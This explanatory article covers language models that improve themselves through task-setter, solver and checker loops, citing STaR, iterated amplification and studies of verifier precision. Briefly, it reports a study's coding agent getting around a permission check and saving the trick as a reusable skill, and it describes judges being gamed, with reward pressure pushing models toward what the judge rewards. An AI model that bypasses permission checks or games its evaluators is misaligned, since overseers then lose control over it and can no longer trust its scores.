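# How a language model can improve itself through specialised AI processes

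## What the idea is and what it builds on

A language model can produce much of the material for its own further training. In one approach, developers start from a single base model and set up several processes with one job each. A task-setter writes practice problems, a solver attempts them, and a checker accepts or rejects the attempts. Training then makes the base model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed, and a controlling program repeats the cycle with the updated model.

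The definition has four parts. The base model is the model the processes come from and whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, the loop updates. Elsewhere the term often means a model fresh from its initial training, but here it can be any model the loop starts from. A specialised process is a copy of the base model with its own instructions, a copy with some extra training, or an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on code. The write-back puts what the processes produced into the base model's weights, which would otherwise stay the same however good the processes' work was. The fourth part is the program that repeats this cycle, and each full pass is called a round. Without repetition, the method would produce only one batch of machine-written training data.

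### The training methods underneath

Pre-training gives a language model most of its knowledge. The training program runs through an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word that came next more probable.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. It takes far less computation than pre-training. But because the model uses the same weights for every task, improving it on one task can make it worse at others.

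Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the outputs that scored well more likely and the rest less likely. The score, or reward, can come from a person, a program or another model.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. Engineers freeze the original weights and train only the added ones, which saves memory. One base model can therefore have many adapters, such as one per job, and engineers can later merge an adapter into the base model's weights.

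Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student can learn to reproduce the teacher's finished text or the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which carry more information. The teacher is usually the larger model, but it can also be a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the solution to the problem. Using such a copy is called self-distillation.

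Post-training is everything that happens after pre-training. Improvements in AI increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the International AI Safety Report.

### A loop for writing stories

*Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes the loop in its simplest form. There, harsimony imagined asking a model for short-story prompts, having the same model write stories from them, and then training the model on those stories, perhaps after picking out the good ones. The cycle would repeat until the model was very good at short stories. This loop has every part of the definition: the same model serves as task-setter and solver under different prompts, the optional selection is the checker, and the training step is the write-back.

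harsimony ran no experiment and was openly unsure of the conclusions, but the reasoning is worth following. Suppose nobody selects. The new stories are about as good as the old ones, so training on them mostly tells the model to write more of what it already writes. harsimony expected a small gain on stories, since the model now specialises in them, and some loss on unrelated tasks.

Selection makes the training set better than the model's average output, so the model can learn from it. This works only if the model writes good stories often enough to fill a training set and the filter can find them. A better model writes good stories more often, which makes the next training set easier to fill, so harsimony expected the gains to speed up at first and then level off at a ceiling set by the filter. Gwern, a commenter under the post, disputed that last claim and thought it more useful to ask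 where new information enters the loop.

### Filtered self-training: STaR

Stories are an awkward place to try this, because no program can mark them. Two months before the post, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had published a working loop for problems that come with an answer key. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It starts from a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with correct answers, and about ten worked examples that show the reasoning as well as the answer. One round goes like this:

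1. The current model attempts every question, writing out its reasoning (the paper's word is "rationale") before it answers.
2. A program compares each answer with the key and keeps the reasoning only where the answer is right.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning arrives at that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as though the model had managed unaided.
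4. The original model goes through fine-tuning on everything kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

The rounds continue until the scores stop rising. Step 3 is needed because a question that the model fails contributes nothing to training, and without hints the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. Step 4 trains the original model afresh each round to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), so the improvement accumulates in the training set.

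Filtering of this kind is a rough form of reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the reasoning and answer that the model writes. Give a reward of 1 when ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of right answers,

J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ],

and the direction in which to move the weights is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ].

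The term for a wrong answer is zero, which has the same effect as deleting the attempt from the training set. STaR simplifies further by using an output close to the most probable one for each question and training several times on the same batch.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only the worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, almost matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size. The team ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best result, so the figure is probably slightly high. In arithmetic, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose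 from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The loop works only if the model has some ability to begin with. The older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic, because it produced too few correct attempts to learn from. The right answers must also be hard to guess. With five options, a blind guess is right about a fifth of the time, and when it is, the filter keeps whatever reasoning came before it. Some of the reasoning that passed was plainly bad, such as a bare statement that the chosen answer had the property the question asked for. Sampling more attempts with more randomness to get a bigger training set let in more bad reasoning and made the models worse.

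Even so, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still called the recipe the backbone of self-training for reasoning in their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.

### Revision, retraining and recursive improvement

A model can also criticise and rewrite an answer without changing its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent (a model in a program that lets it take actions) fixing a bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. This improves the patch but leaves the model unchanged. If developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same error messages affect every future task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, based on which object changes, regardless of where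 the criticism comes from.

Ordinary retraining also changes the weights, but it relies on people to write new examples or rate outputs. A self-improvement loop can use a lot of human data too, provided that the model trains on its own selected output. In STaR, the questions, answer keys and ten worked examples all came from people or from human-made datasets. The model wrote thousands of pieces of reasoning linking the questions to the answers, which would have been expensive to commission.

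The idea is most often confused with recursive self-improvement, which goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed the term to self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this definition, and the 2026 surveys mostly keep to it. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish improvements that last into later sessions from those that change how the system generates, judges or accepts its future updates. Liu and colleagues call the machinery that handles these updates the "improver".

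A system can rewrite its improver without making it better, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, puts revised improvers and verifiably better ones on separate levels of its scale. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" for telling them apart. Researchers apply an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the resulting systems. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 had made this comparison with both the starting system and the budget matched.

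Results from such comparisons are mixed. Liu and colleagues report results for MetaRSI, a system that revises its own rules for updating. The revised improver gained 7.2 points in the next stage, compared with 4.9 for the unrevised one, though both improvers' gains shrank over later stages. For AIDE², an AI research agent, the two sides finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, a difference too small to show which did better.

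By these standards, STaR produces lasting improvement but probably nothing more, because its rules for sampling, filtering and training never change. The model that writes the training set is part of the improvement process, and it does get better. Because every round trains the same original model, STaR comes fairly close to a swap test of the model that writes the training set. But the standard setting also increases the number of training steps by 20% per round, so a later round's advantage could partly come from longer training.

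The word "self-improving" can have an even stronger meaning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reserves the phrase "continually self-improving" for an AI that can, on its own, improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. The four-part definition does not require this, so a loop can satisfy it while being slower and more wasteful than a competent team of engineers.

### Borderline cases

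Some agents change only their own notes. They store lessons from past attempts, or small programs that worked, and look them up later. Liu and colleagues count these retained changes as persistent improvement, alongside changes to the weights. That is sensible for many purposes, because the agent does perform differently afterwards. The four-part definition excludes such changes because the base model stays the same, and deleting the notes would restore the agent's old behaviour.

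Skills that an agent saves outside a model can still end up in a model's weights through training. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and scores well with it. A model trained on that agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would then not remove it from the model. The survey by Chen and colleagues notes that some methods deliberately move recent experience from the prompt into the weights during a periodic "sleep" phase. Those methods have a write-back, so they fit the definition if the cycle repeats.

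A larger model teaching a smaller one is different from a model improving itself. In a reply to harsimony, Gwern describes an OpenAI example in which a large version of GPT-3 translated sentences into French and a small version trained on the translations. The small model became much better at translating. Gwern argues that a handful of simple sentences contain very little information about French, so the small model must have known most of it already and only needed to learn which task to do.

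This is distillation, and on its own it is not a self-improvement loop, because the student learned from a different model and the teacher did not improve. It does count as one when the teacher is derived from the student. For example, developers can copy the base model, train the copy to excel at mathematics and then distil it back into the base model. The copy is then one of the specialised processes, and the distillation is the write-back. Self-distillation qualifies more directly, because the teacher and student share the same weights and the teacher only has extra information in its prompt.

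The hardest case is a loop in which a person selects the data. harsimony allowed for human filtering of the stories, and another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was already improving its assistants with model output that people had filtered. In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort human involvement into three grades: a person reviews each change, a person only audits the results of an automatic signal and decides what to release, or a person does neither. Nearly all the work they cover falls in the middle grade.

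That middle grade clearly fits the definition, since the program can still run from one round to the next without waiting for anyone. If a person approves every training example, the model still learns from its own output, but only as fast as the person can check it, so the loop is better described as human-supervised training on model-written data. In practice, a loop can fall between the two, as when a person reads one story in fifty and adjusts the filter accordingly.

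## Dividing the work among specialised processes

In STaR, one model writes the reasoning and a short program compares each answer with the key, which is about as little division of work as a loop can have. Loops without an answer key need another way to judge attempts. A solver that keeps failing may need feedback on its mistakes, and one that runs out of problems needs new ones. A single model could do all of these jobs under one set of instructions, but each job has a different measure of success. A solver should reach right answers, while a checker should tell right answers from wrong ones, including wrong ones that look convincing. Separate processes let developers give each job its own examples, reward and test.

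The easiest way to optimise a process is to change its prompt, because the weights stay the same and developers can create a new role in minutes. The information in a prompt can matter more than the wording of its instructions. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) points out that when a model cannot find the flaw in a solution by itself, it often can if its prompt includes a correct solution for comparison.

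Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of one job done well, but full copies require a lot of hardware. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) needed four data-centre graphics processors to work with six copies of fairly small models. They suggested that the copies could share weights, which adapters make possible.

The third option is to train the process with its own reinforcement learning. For example, a checker can judge thousands of answers and receive a reward for each correct verdict. This requires a way to know which verdicts are correct.

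### Where the idea comes from

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or speech recognition, rather than as a single agent that rewrites itself. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, so the collection will come to include "the service of developing new services". Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. A system that builds AI systems is itself a product of AI research, so better research tools can improve it too. Improvement is then recursive across the collection, although no single part modifies itself.

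The proposal also separates development from use. A translation system does not need to include the components used to build translation systems, and developers can test a stable product before releasing it.

Drexler's scheme uses specialised processes, but their gains accumulate in a stock of tools and components instead of being written back into a base model. The scheme also assumes that the systems are diverse, and Drexler wrote that independent checks depend on this diversity. Since 2019, however, developers have mostly trained a few large general models and adapted them to many tasks, so today's specialised services are often built on the same model and may share its faults.

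*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to answer or even to judge. A person works with several copies of the model. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask one copy about costs, another about usefulness and a third about risks, and then combine the answers. If H is the person and X the model, this team is written Amplify^H(X). Training then teaches X to give directly the answer that the team reached in several steps. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic version as repeatedly training a model to imitate the amplified version of itself. The method is often called iterated amplification and distillation, because the imitation step is a form of distillation.

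In practice, four processes run in parallel:

1. H and copies of X answer sampled questions, and a program records every subquestion and final answer that H produces.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, which saves the person's time.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

The method was tested on five toy problems. In one, X sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where an item ends up after k shuffles. A hand-written program replaced the person and split the problem in half. To find an item's position after eight shuffles, it asked X for the position after four, then for the position after four more. Once X can handle four shuffles, the program and X together can handle eight. X then learns to do eight in a single step, so together they can handle sixteen.

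The method solved all five problems and was at worst modestly slower than training on the right answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation.

X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team's next answers depended on X getting several subquestions right. Suppose X answers questions about four shuffles correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. A team that needs two such answers to solve a question about eight shuffles will be right about 98% of the time. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly at each step.

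The method assumes that several coordinated copies of the model, X, do better than one. The advantage can be small, because X can still learn from a team that performs 10% better. But the toy problems were designed to split neatly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. The copies of X were also identical, and only the coordinator had a different job, so the gain came mostly from breaking up the problem rather than from specialised skill.

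*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes three ways AI can improve AI: writing better code and designs, producing better data, and dividing the work. Dividing the work lets each member of a group specialise, which saves resources that the group can use to grow and specialise further. The paper gives the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food. A loop with a write-back combines the second and third ways, since dividing the work is supposed to produce better training data.

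Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in current groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the "specialist" may be a generalist with a different prompt. The gains often come just from running many copies at once. They leave open how much more copies of the same model can achieve as a group than separately.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for splitting the work has four premises:

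1. Some of the jobs are easier than solving the whole problem.
2. A process trained for one job does it better than a generalist.
3. Different processes make different mistakes, so they can catch each other's.
4. Training can return the gains to one model.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the subject. Checking a completed Sudoku grid against the rules is much easier than filling it in, but a model that gives a wrong date from memory has nothing to check it against. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic. It also found that models were generally better at checking the kinds of problem they were better at solving. A checker is therefore likely to be weakest on the kinds of problem where the solver most needs help.

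The second premise has good evidence behind it when "trained" means more than given a new prompt. Wu and Raghunathan trained checkers of several sizes to guide the same solver, a model with eight billion weights, through hard mathematics problems. The solver eventually got 20.6% right with an untrained checker of eight billion weights, 21.7% with a trained checker of only 1.7 billion, 26.4% with a trained checker of four billion, and 27.4% with a trained checker of eight billion.

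A strong general-purpose model may already do a specialised process's work, such as checking answers, while it solves a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suspect that this self-checking is why asking the newer models to check their own finished answers added almost nothing.

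The third premise is the weakest. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they start with the same gaps and misconceptions.

Lu and colleagues measured how much this similarity weakens checking. They used "verifier gain", the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy, to estimate how much filtering improves the answers. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. This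 is a problem for a self-improvement loop because each round is meant to produce a better solver.

Using unrelated models only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Looking for disagreement does not solve the problem either, because there is no contradiction to find when models share an error and are consistent about it (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

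Developers can make the processes less likely to repeat each other's mistakes by giving them different information. Running code shows what it does, even when the model has misunderstood it. A copy of the model with the correct solution in its prompt can catch mistakes that it would otherwise have made itself. These remedies are more convincing than just assigning a copy a different role, but they need tests or reference solutions. Developers can also train the copies on different data, in the hope that they will become less alike.

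The fourth premise can fail even if the group works well. Some of the benefit may come from running several processes on each question, and a single model may not be able to reproduce that benefit. Training a model for one job can also make it worse at another, and this problem grows when developers want to combine specialists in whole fields such as mathematics and coding.

### Evidence that skill passes between roles

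Subramaniam and colleagues tried to make six copies of one base model become different from one another by training three as solvers and three as critics. The solvers answered each problem, the critics read summaries of the answers and wrote new answers, and a majority vote decided the final answer without an answer key. Each solver then trained only on its own first answers that matched the vote. Each critic trained on its own exchanges that ended at the majority answer, including some in which the first answer was wrong and the discussion corrected it.

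Each dataset supplied 500 problems for training and another 500 for testing. One dataset came from the three easiest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. On it, Phi-3, a model with four billion weights, scored 45.6% alone and 58.8% after one round of this training. Untrained copies of Phi-3 reached 53.4% by debating, so more than half of the improvement came from debate rather than specialisation.

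Training mattered more over time. By the fifth round, the Phi-3 group had reached 66.0%, and a group made from Mistral, a model with seven billion weights, had risen from 22.5% after one round to 28.2%. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained a single model on the winning answers, its score peaked after one round and then declined as its answers became more alike. The six copies' answers stayed as varied on one measure and became more varied on another.

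But both measures compare the text of the answers, and copies can word their reasoning differently and still make the same mistake. If enough of them do, the mistake wins the vote and becomes training data. The improvement is also limited to the group, because answering a question still requires all six copies. The team mentions distilling the debate into one model to save computation but did not try it. Their experiment therefore supports using separate roles to keep a loop going for longer, but it does not show whether the base model would benefit.

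In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one skill transfers to another within the same model. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes, for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. They checked these judgements against reference answers. The training data for judging contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

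The table shows average problem-solving scores across six mathematics benchmarks and the average solution length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion weights | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion weights | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

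Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much less. Training to solve did little to improve checking. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to check raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve raised it only to 46.0%. Training to solve made the middle model worse at checking and the largest model better. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3%.

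Training to check raised the smallest model's score on the MATH500 benchmark more than training to solve did, but training to solve did not help much. When the model took a majority vote over its attempts, it scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. A model can also check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results, so training to check may partly be training to solve. Even so, the finding matters for a loop with several roles, because practice in one role can help with others.

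Wu and Raghunathan come closest to a model that improves itself through specialised processes, because they use a specialised checker and train the solver to absorb its help into its own weights. They used Qwen3-8B for both roles. They trained the checker by self-distillation, in which one copy of the model saw the reference solution and another copy learned to produce the same feedback without seeing it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the checker for correct verdicts.

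They then froze the checker and used it to train a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The solver attempted a problem, received the checker's feedback and revised its work. It earned a reward only if the final answer was right, with no direct reward for the first attempt. Even so, the accuracy of its first attempts without the checker rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems. On problems that the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 of its attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

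To test how much of this came from the checker's special training, the researchers repeated the solver's training with feedback from an untrained checker, so that the model was in effect criticising itself. The results below combine both groups of problems.

| Solver's further training | First attempt | After up to 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
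| With the trained checker's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Practising with feedback, even without a specialised checker, accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. The specialised checker added the other 1.4 points, and about four points after repeated revisions. Self-criticism was more useful here than Lu and colleagues' results might suggest, probably because the solver's reward still came from known answers. Bad feedback could therefore waste an attempt but not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

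Wu and Raghunathan propose continuing to train the checker and the solver in turn, with the better solver producing harder mistakes for the next checker to learn from. They completed only one round, with one model size for the solver, so it is unknown whether a second trained checker would improve the solver again.

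## How a checker decides what the model learns from

When a loop trains on selected outputs, the checker in effect chooses the training set. The base model learns to imitate whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. Wu and Raghunathan's solver avoided this problem because the correct answers were known.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

Suppose a model gets three attempts in ten right. Training on all ten mostly teaches it to keep getting three in ten right. If a checker can pick out the right attempts even slightly better than chance, the attempts it selects are right more often than the model's average, and the model can improve by imitating them. Researchers call this difference in accuracy the generation-verification gap.

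Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formula. Let f be the solver, g the checker and J(f) the average score of the solver's outputs. Write f[g] for those outputs after the checker has filtered them. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

If training reproduces the quality of the filtered outputs to within an error ε, the next model improves by at least gap(f, g) − ε. When the same model is both solver and checker and no outside information enters, the gap is almost the only source of improvement. (Training can also teach a model to put its answers in the format a benchmark expects, which raises scores without improving the answers.)

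Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from 2023 and 2024, which are weak by today's standards. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. Qwen2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its attempts raised that by 17 percentage points. The versions with seven billion weights or fewer gained nothing, because they couldn't carry out the check even though it is easy in principle.

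On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point at every size. Song and colleagues expected this because they think a model either has learned a fact or hasn't.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that a model can partly learn a fact. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Large commercial models showed the same pattern. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

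Those altered scores came from the researchers, though. In a loop, the checker has to reject the model's own wrong answers, which the model wrote because it rated them as plausible. That may be why the gap on trivia was so small. Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on an updated fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a checker of this kind could let outdated answers into the training set.

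### The precision formula

Three rates determine how good the selected attempts are. Let s be the share of attempts that the solver gets right, a the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The last of these is the checker's blind spot. Precision is then

precision = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

If a model makes 100 attempts and 30 are right, a checker that accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones lets through 27 right and 14 wrong. Its precision, the share of accepted attempts that are right, is 27/41, or 66%. If the checker accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, it would let through 3.5 of them on average, and precision would rise to 89%. If it instead accepted every right attempt but still accepted 20% of wrong ones, precision would rise to only 68%.

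The formula is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that an accepted attempt is right are the solver's original odds, s/(1 − s), multiplied by a/b. The first checker multiplies the solver's odds by 4.5 and the second by 18. If a equals b, using the checker is no better than choosing attempts at random.

A checker's precision drops sharply on harder problems, even if the checker itself doesn't change. If the solver gets only 5% right, precision falls to 19% for the first checker and 49% for the second, so most of the answers either one accepts are wrong. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that in practice the blind spot may also grow on harder problems.

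This helps explain why self-checking loops need a reasonably capable model to start with. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested one such loop on logic puzzles with Google's Gemma 3 models. The one-billion-weight model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the four-billion-weight model improved by 31% relative to its starting score. The paper estimated that a model must already solve about 30% of the puzzles before the checker's signal outweighs its noise. That threshold comes from one kind of puzzle and one family of models, so it could be quite different for other tasks.

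### Does the filter set a ceiling?

The ceiling that harsimony predicted is the point at which the filter can no longer tell a very good story from an excellent one.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a version of this for linear regression, where a model fits a set of numbers θ to data. The model generates new data, a checker discards what looks inconsistent with its own knowledge, and the model fits itself again to the rest. The checker's knowledge centres on an estimate θ_c, which may differ from the truth. After k rounds, the model's distance from the checker's estimate obeys

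E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. So the model ends up at θ_c, wherever that is. A stricter checker gets it there sooner but does not change the destination. A slightly biased checker can still help in early rounds, because filtering removes more random error than it adds bias. Later the model takes on the checker's bias, and the gains stop or reverse.

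Yi and colleagues saw similar curves in small neural networks, which are closer to language models than linear regression is. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and ran it through 40 rounds with a checker trained on 60,000 real images. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000 images. With checkers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or declined. The generator was trained on only 500 real images, so most of the new information must have come from the checker.

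Gwern used Go as a counterexample to harsimony's claim. AlphaGo and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, had nothing one would ordinarily call a filter, yet they kept improving with more computation. The rules of Go are enough to generate new information, because a program can always play out another position. harsimony replied that the opponent acts as the filter in self-play. Against an opponent that moves at random, a model soon wins every game and has nothing more to learn from the results. Gwern answered that a suitable program could work out the rules from those games and then practise against itself.

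I think the ceiling is real when a fixed judge is the only source of new information, as in the story-writing loop. It describes Go poorly, because the rules score any finished game correctly no matter how strong the players are.

A model that learns from its own judgements soon stops improving. Song and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen1.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the gap between the accuracy of all a model's answers and the accuracy of those it judged to be good. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at a similar speed for every size.

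### Kinds of checker

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by running and testing code, then trained judges, and finally a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. In the work they surveyed, models improved more in loops with more reliable checkers, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. The most reliable checkers also cover the fewest tasks.

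| Checker | What acceptance establishes | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its assumptions | The formal statement isn't the one people meant |
| Running the program | It runs without a detected error | It runs but does the wrong thing |
| Unit tests | It gives the right output on the tested inputs | It fails on other inputs |
| Trained judge | It looks like work that earned good marks | Superficial features raise the mark |
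| The model's own opinion | The model finds no fault | The model has the same misconception as the answer |
| Majority vote | It is the model's most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |

Even formal checking has a theoretical limit. If a program may propose any change to itself, including changes that exploit the checker, no checker that always finishes can both reject every false improvement and accept every real one (*The Self-Improvement Problem*, 2026). Limiting the time and the number of proposals makes both guarantees possible, but only for the limited score being measured. Practical loops already have such limits, so the impossibility result mostly concerns claims about unlimited self-modification.

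Trained judges are popular because they can mark almost anything. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, language-model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. These biases matter more in a self-improvement loop, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards.

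Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, show how a judge can be gamed on GameCraft-Bench, a benchmark in which a model writes a complete video game and GPT-5.5 watches it run and marks it on several qualities. Without changing the code, the researchers replaced the game's plain coloured rectangles with ready-made pictures, which raised the art score to 1.8 times its previous value. Real pictures should perhaps raise an art score, but pictures chosen at random raised it as much as pictures chosen to fit the game. Consistent marking does not prevent this kind of gaming, since this judge gave nearly identical marks whenever it saw the same frame.

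Having a model judge its own work takes even fewer resources. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own answers ten times with no outside check. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and adding a single outside check in the third round restarted progress. They also report that rewards based on a model's confidence tend to reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about.

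Majority voting has the same weakness in a simpler form. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and its most common wrong answer in 25%. The vote picks the right answer, and training makes the model give it more often. If the percentages are reversed, training reinforces the mistake. Gwern pointed out that a model gets no new information by repeating itself twenty times. The repetition can bring out an ability the model already has, but he thought this would work only once.

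### What a stricter test is worth

Most experiments on self-improvement change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the checker matters. Zhou and colleagues kept the training method and the number of examples fixed and changed only the test used to select the examples.

The main task came from GameCraft-Bench. Given a one-paragraph description, the model had to write a whole project for the Godot game engine, including settings, scenes and scripts. The strict test started the project without a display and accepted it only if the engine exited normally and reported no errors reading or loading the files. This pass-or-fail test used no judge and gave no score that could be inflated.

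The solver was Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on 111 reference projects. In each round it made eight attempts at each of the 111 training descriptions. A program kept up to two different working projects per description and added them to the reference projects. The researchers then trained a new adapter for the original model on the enlarged set. They tested each version on 25 descriptions of horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games, genres absent from the training data.

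The share of attempts that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Repeating the training with three different random seeds gave similar averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%, so the rise wasn't due to luck. With 32 attempts per description, the first model produced at least one working project for 84% of the descriptions, and the models from the second and third rounds did so for all of them.

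A project can launch without matching its description. A separate judge, which played no part in training, counted the projects that both launched and followed the description, and these rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts. The number of projects that launched, which is what the test measured, grew faster. By these figures, the share of launching projects that followed the description fell from about 57% to about 34%.

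Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient test to see whether the strict one was responsible for the gain. The lenient test opened and closed each project, ignoring most errors, and accepted 887 of the first model's 888 attempts, only 73 of which passed the strict test. Both versions of the round added 67 projects, but 54 of those from the lenient version were broken. After training on the lenient version's projects, the model produced projects that launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% before, so it showed none of the gain from the strict version.

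Adding 67 copies of reference projects instead lowered the rate to 5.6%, so extra training on good projects doesn't explain the gain either. Choosing the same number of projects from a later round's output raised the rate to 22.4%, so a better solver supplied better training examples as well as more of them.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Launching either happens or doesn't, so Zhou and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests to measure the effect of precision more finely. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on sets of 1,300 solutions each. The sets covered the same problems and differed only in how many solutions were right. The table compares the model's gains on new problems with what they would be if they were exactly proportional to precision.

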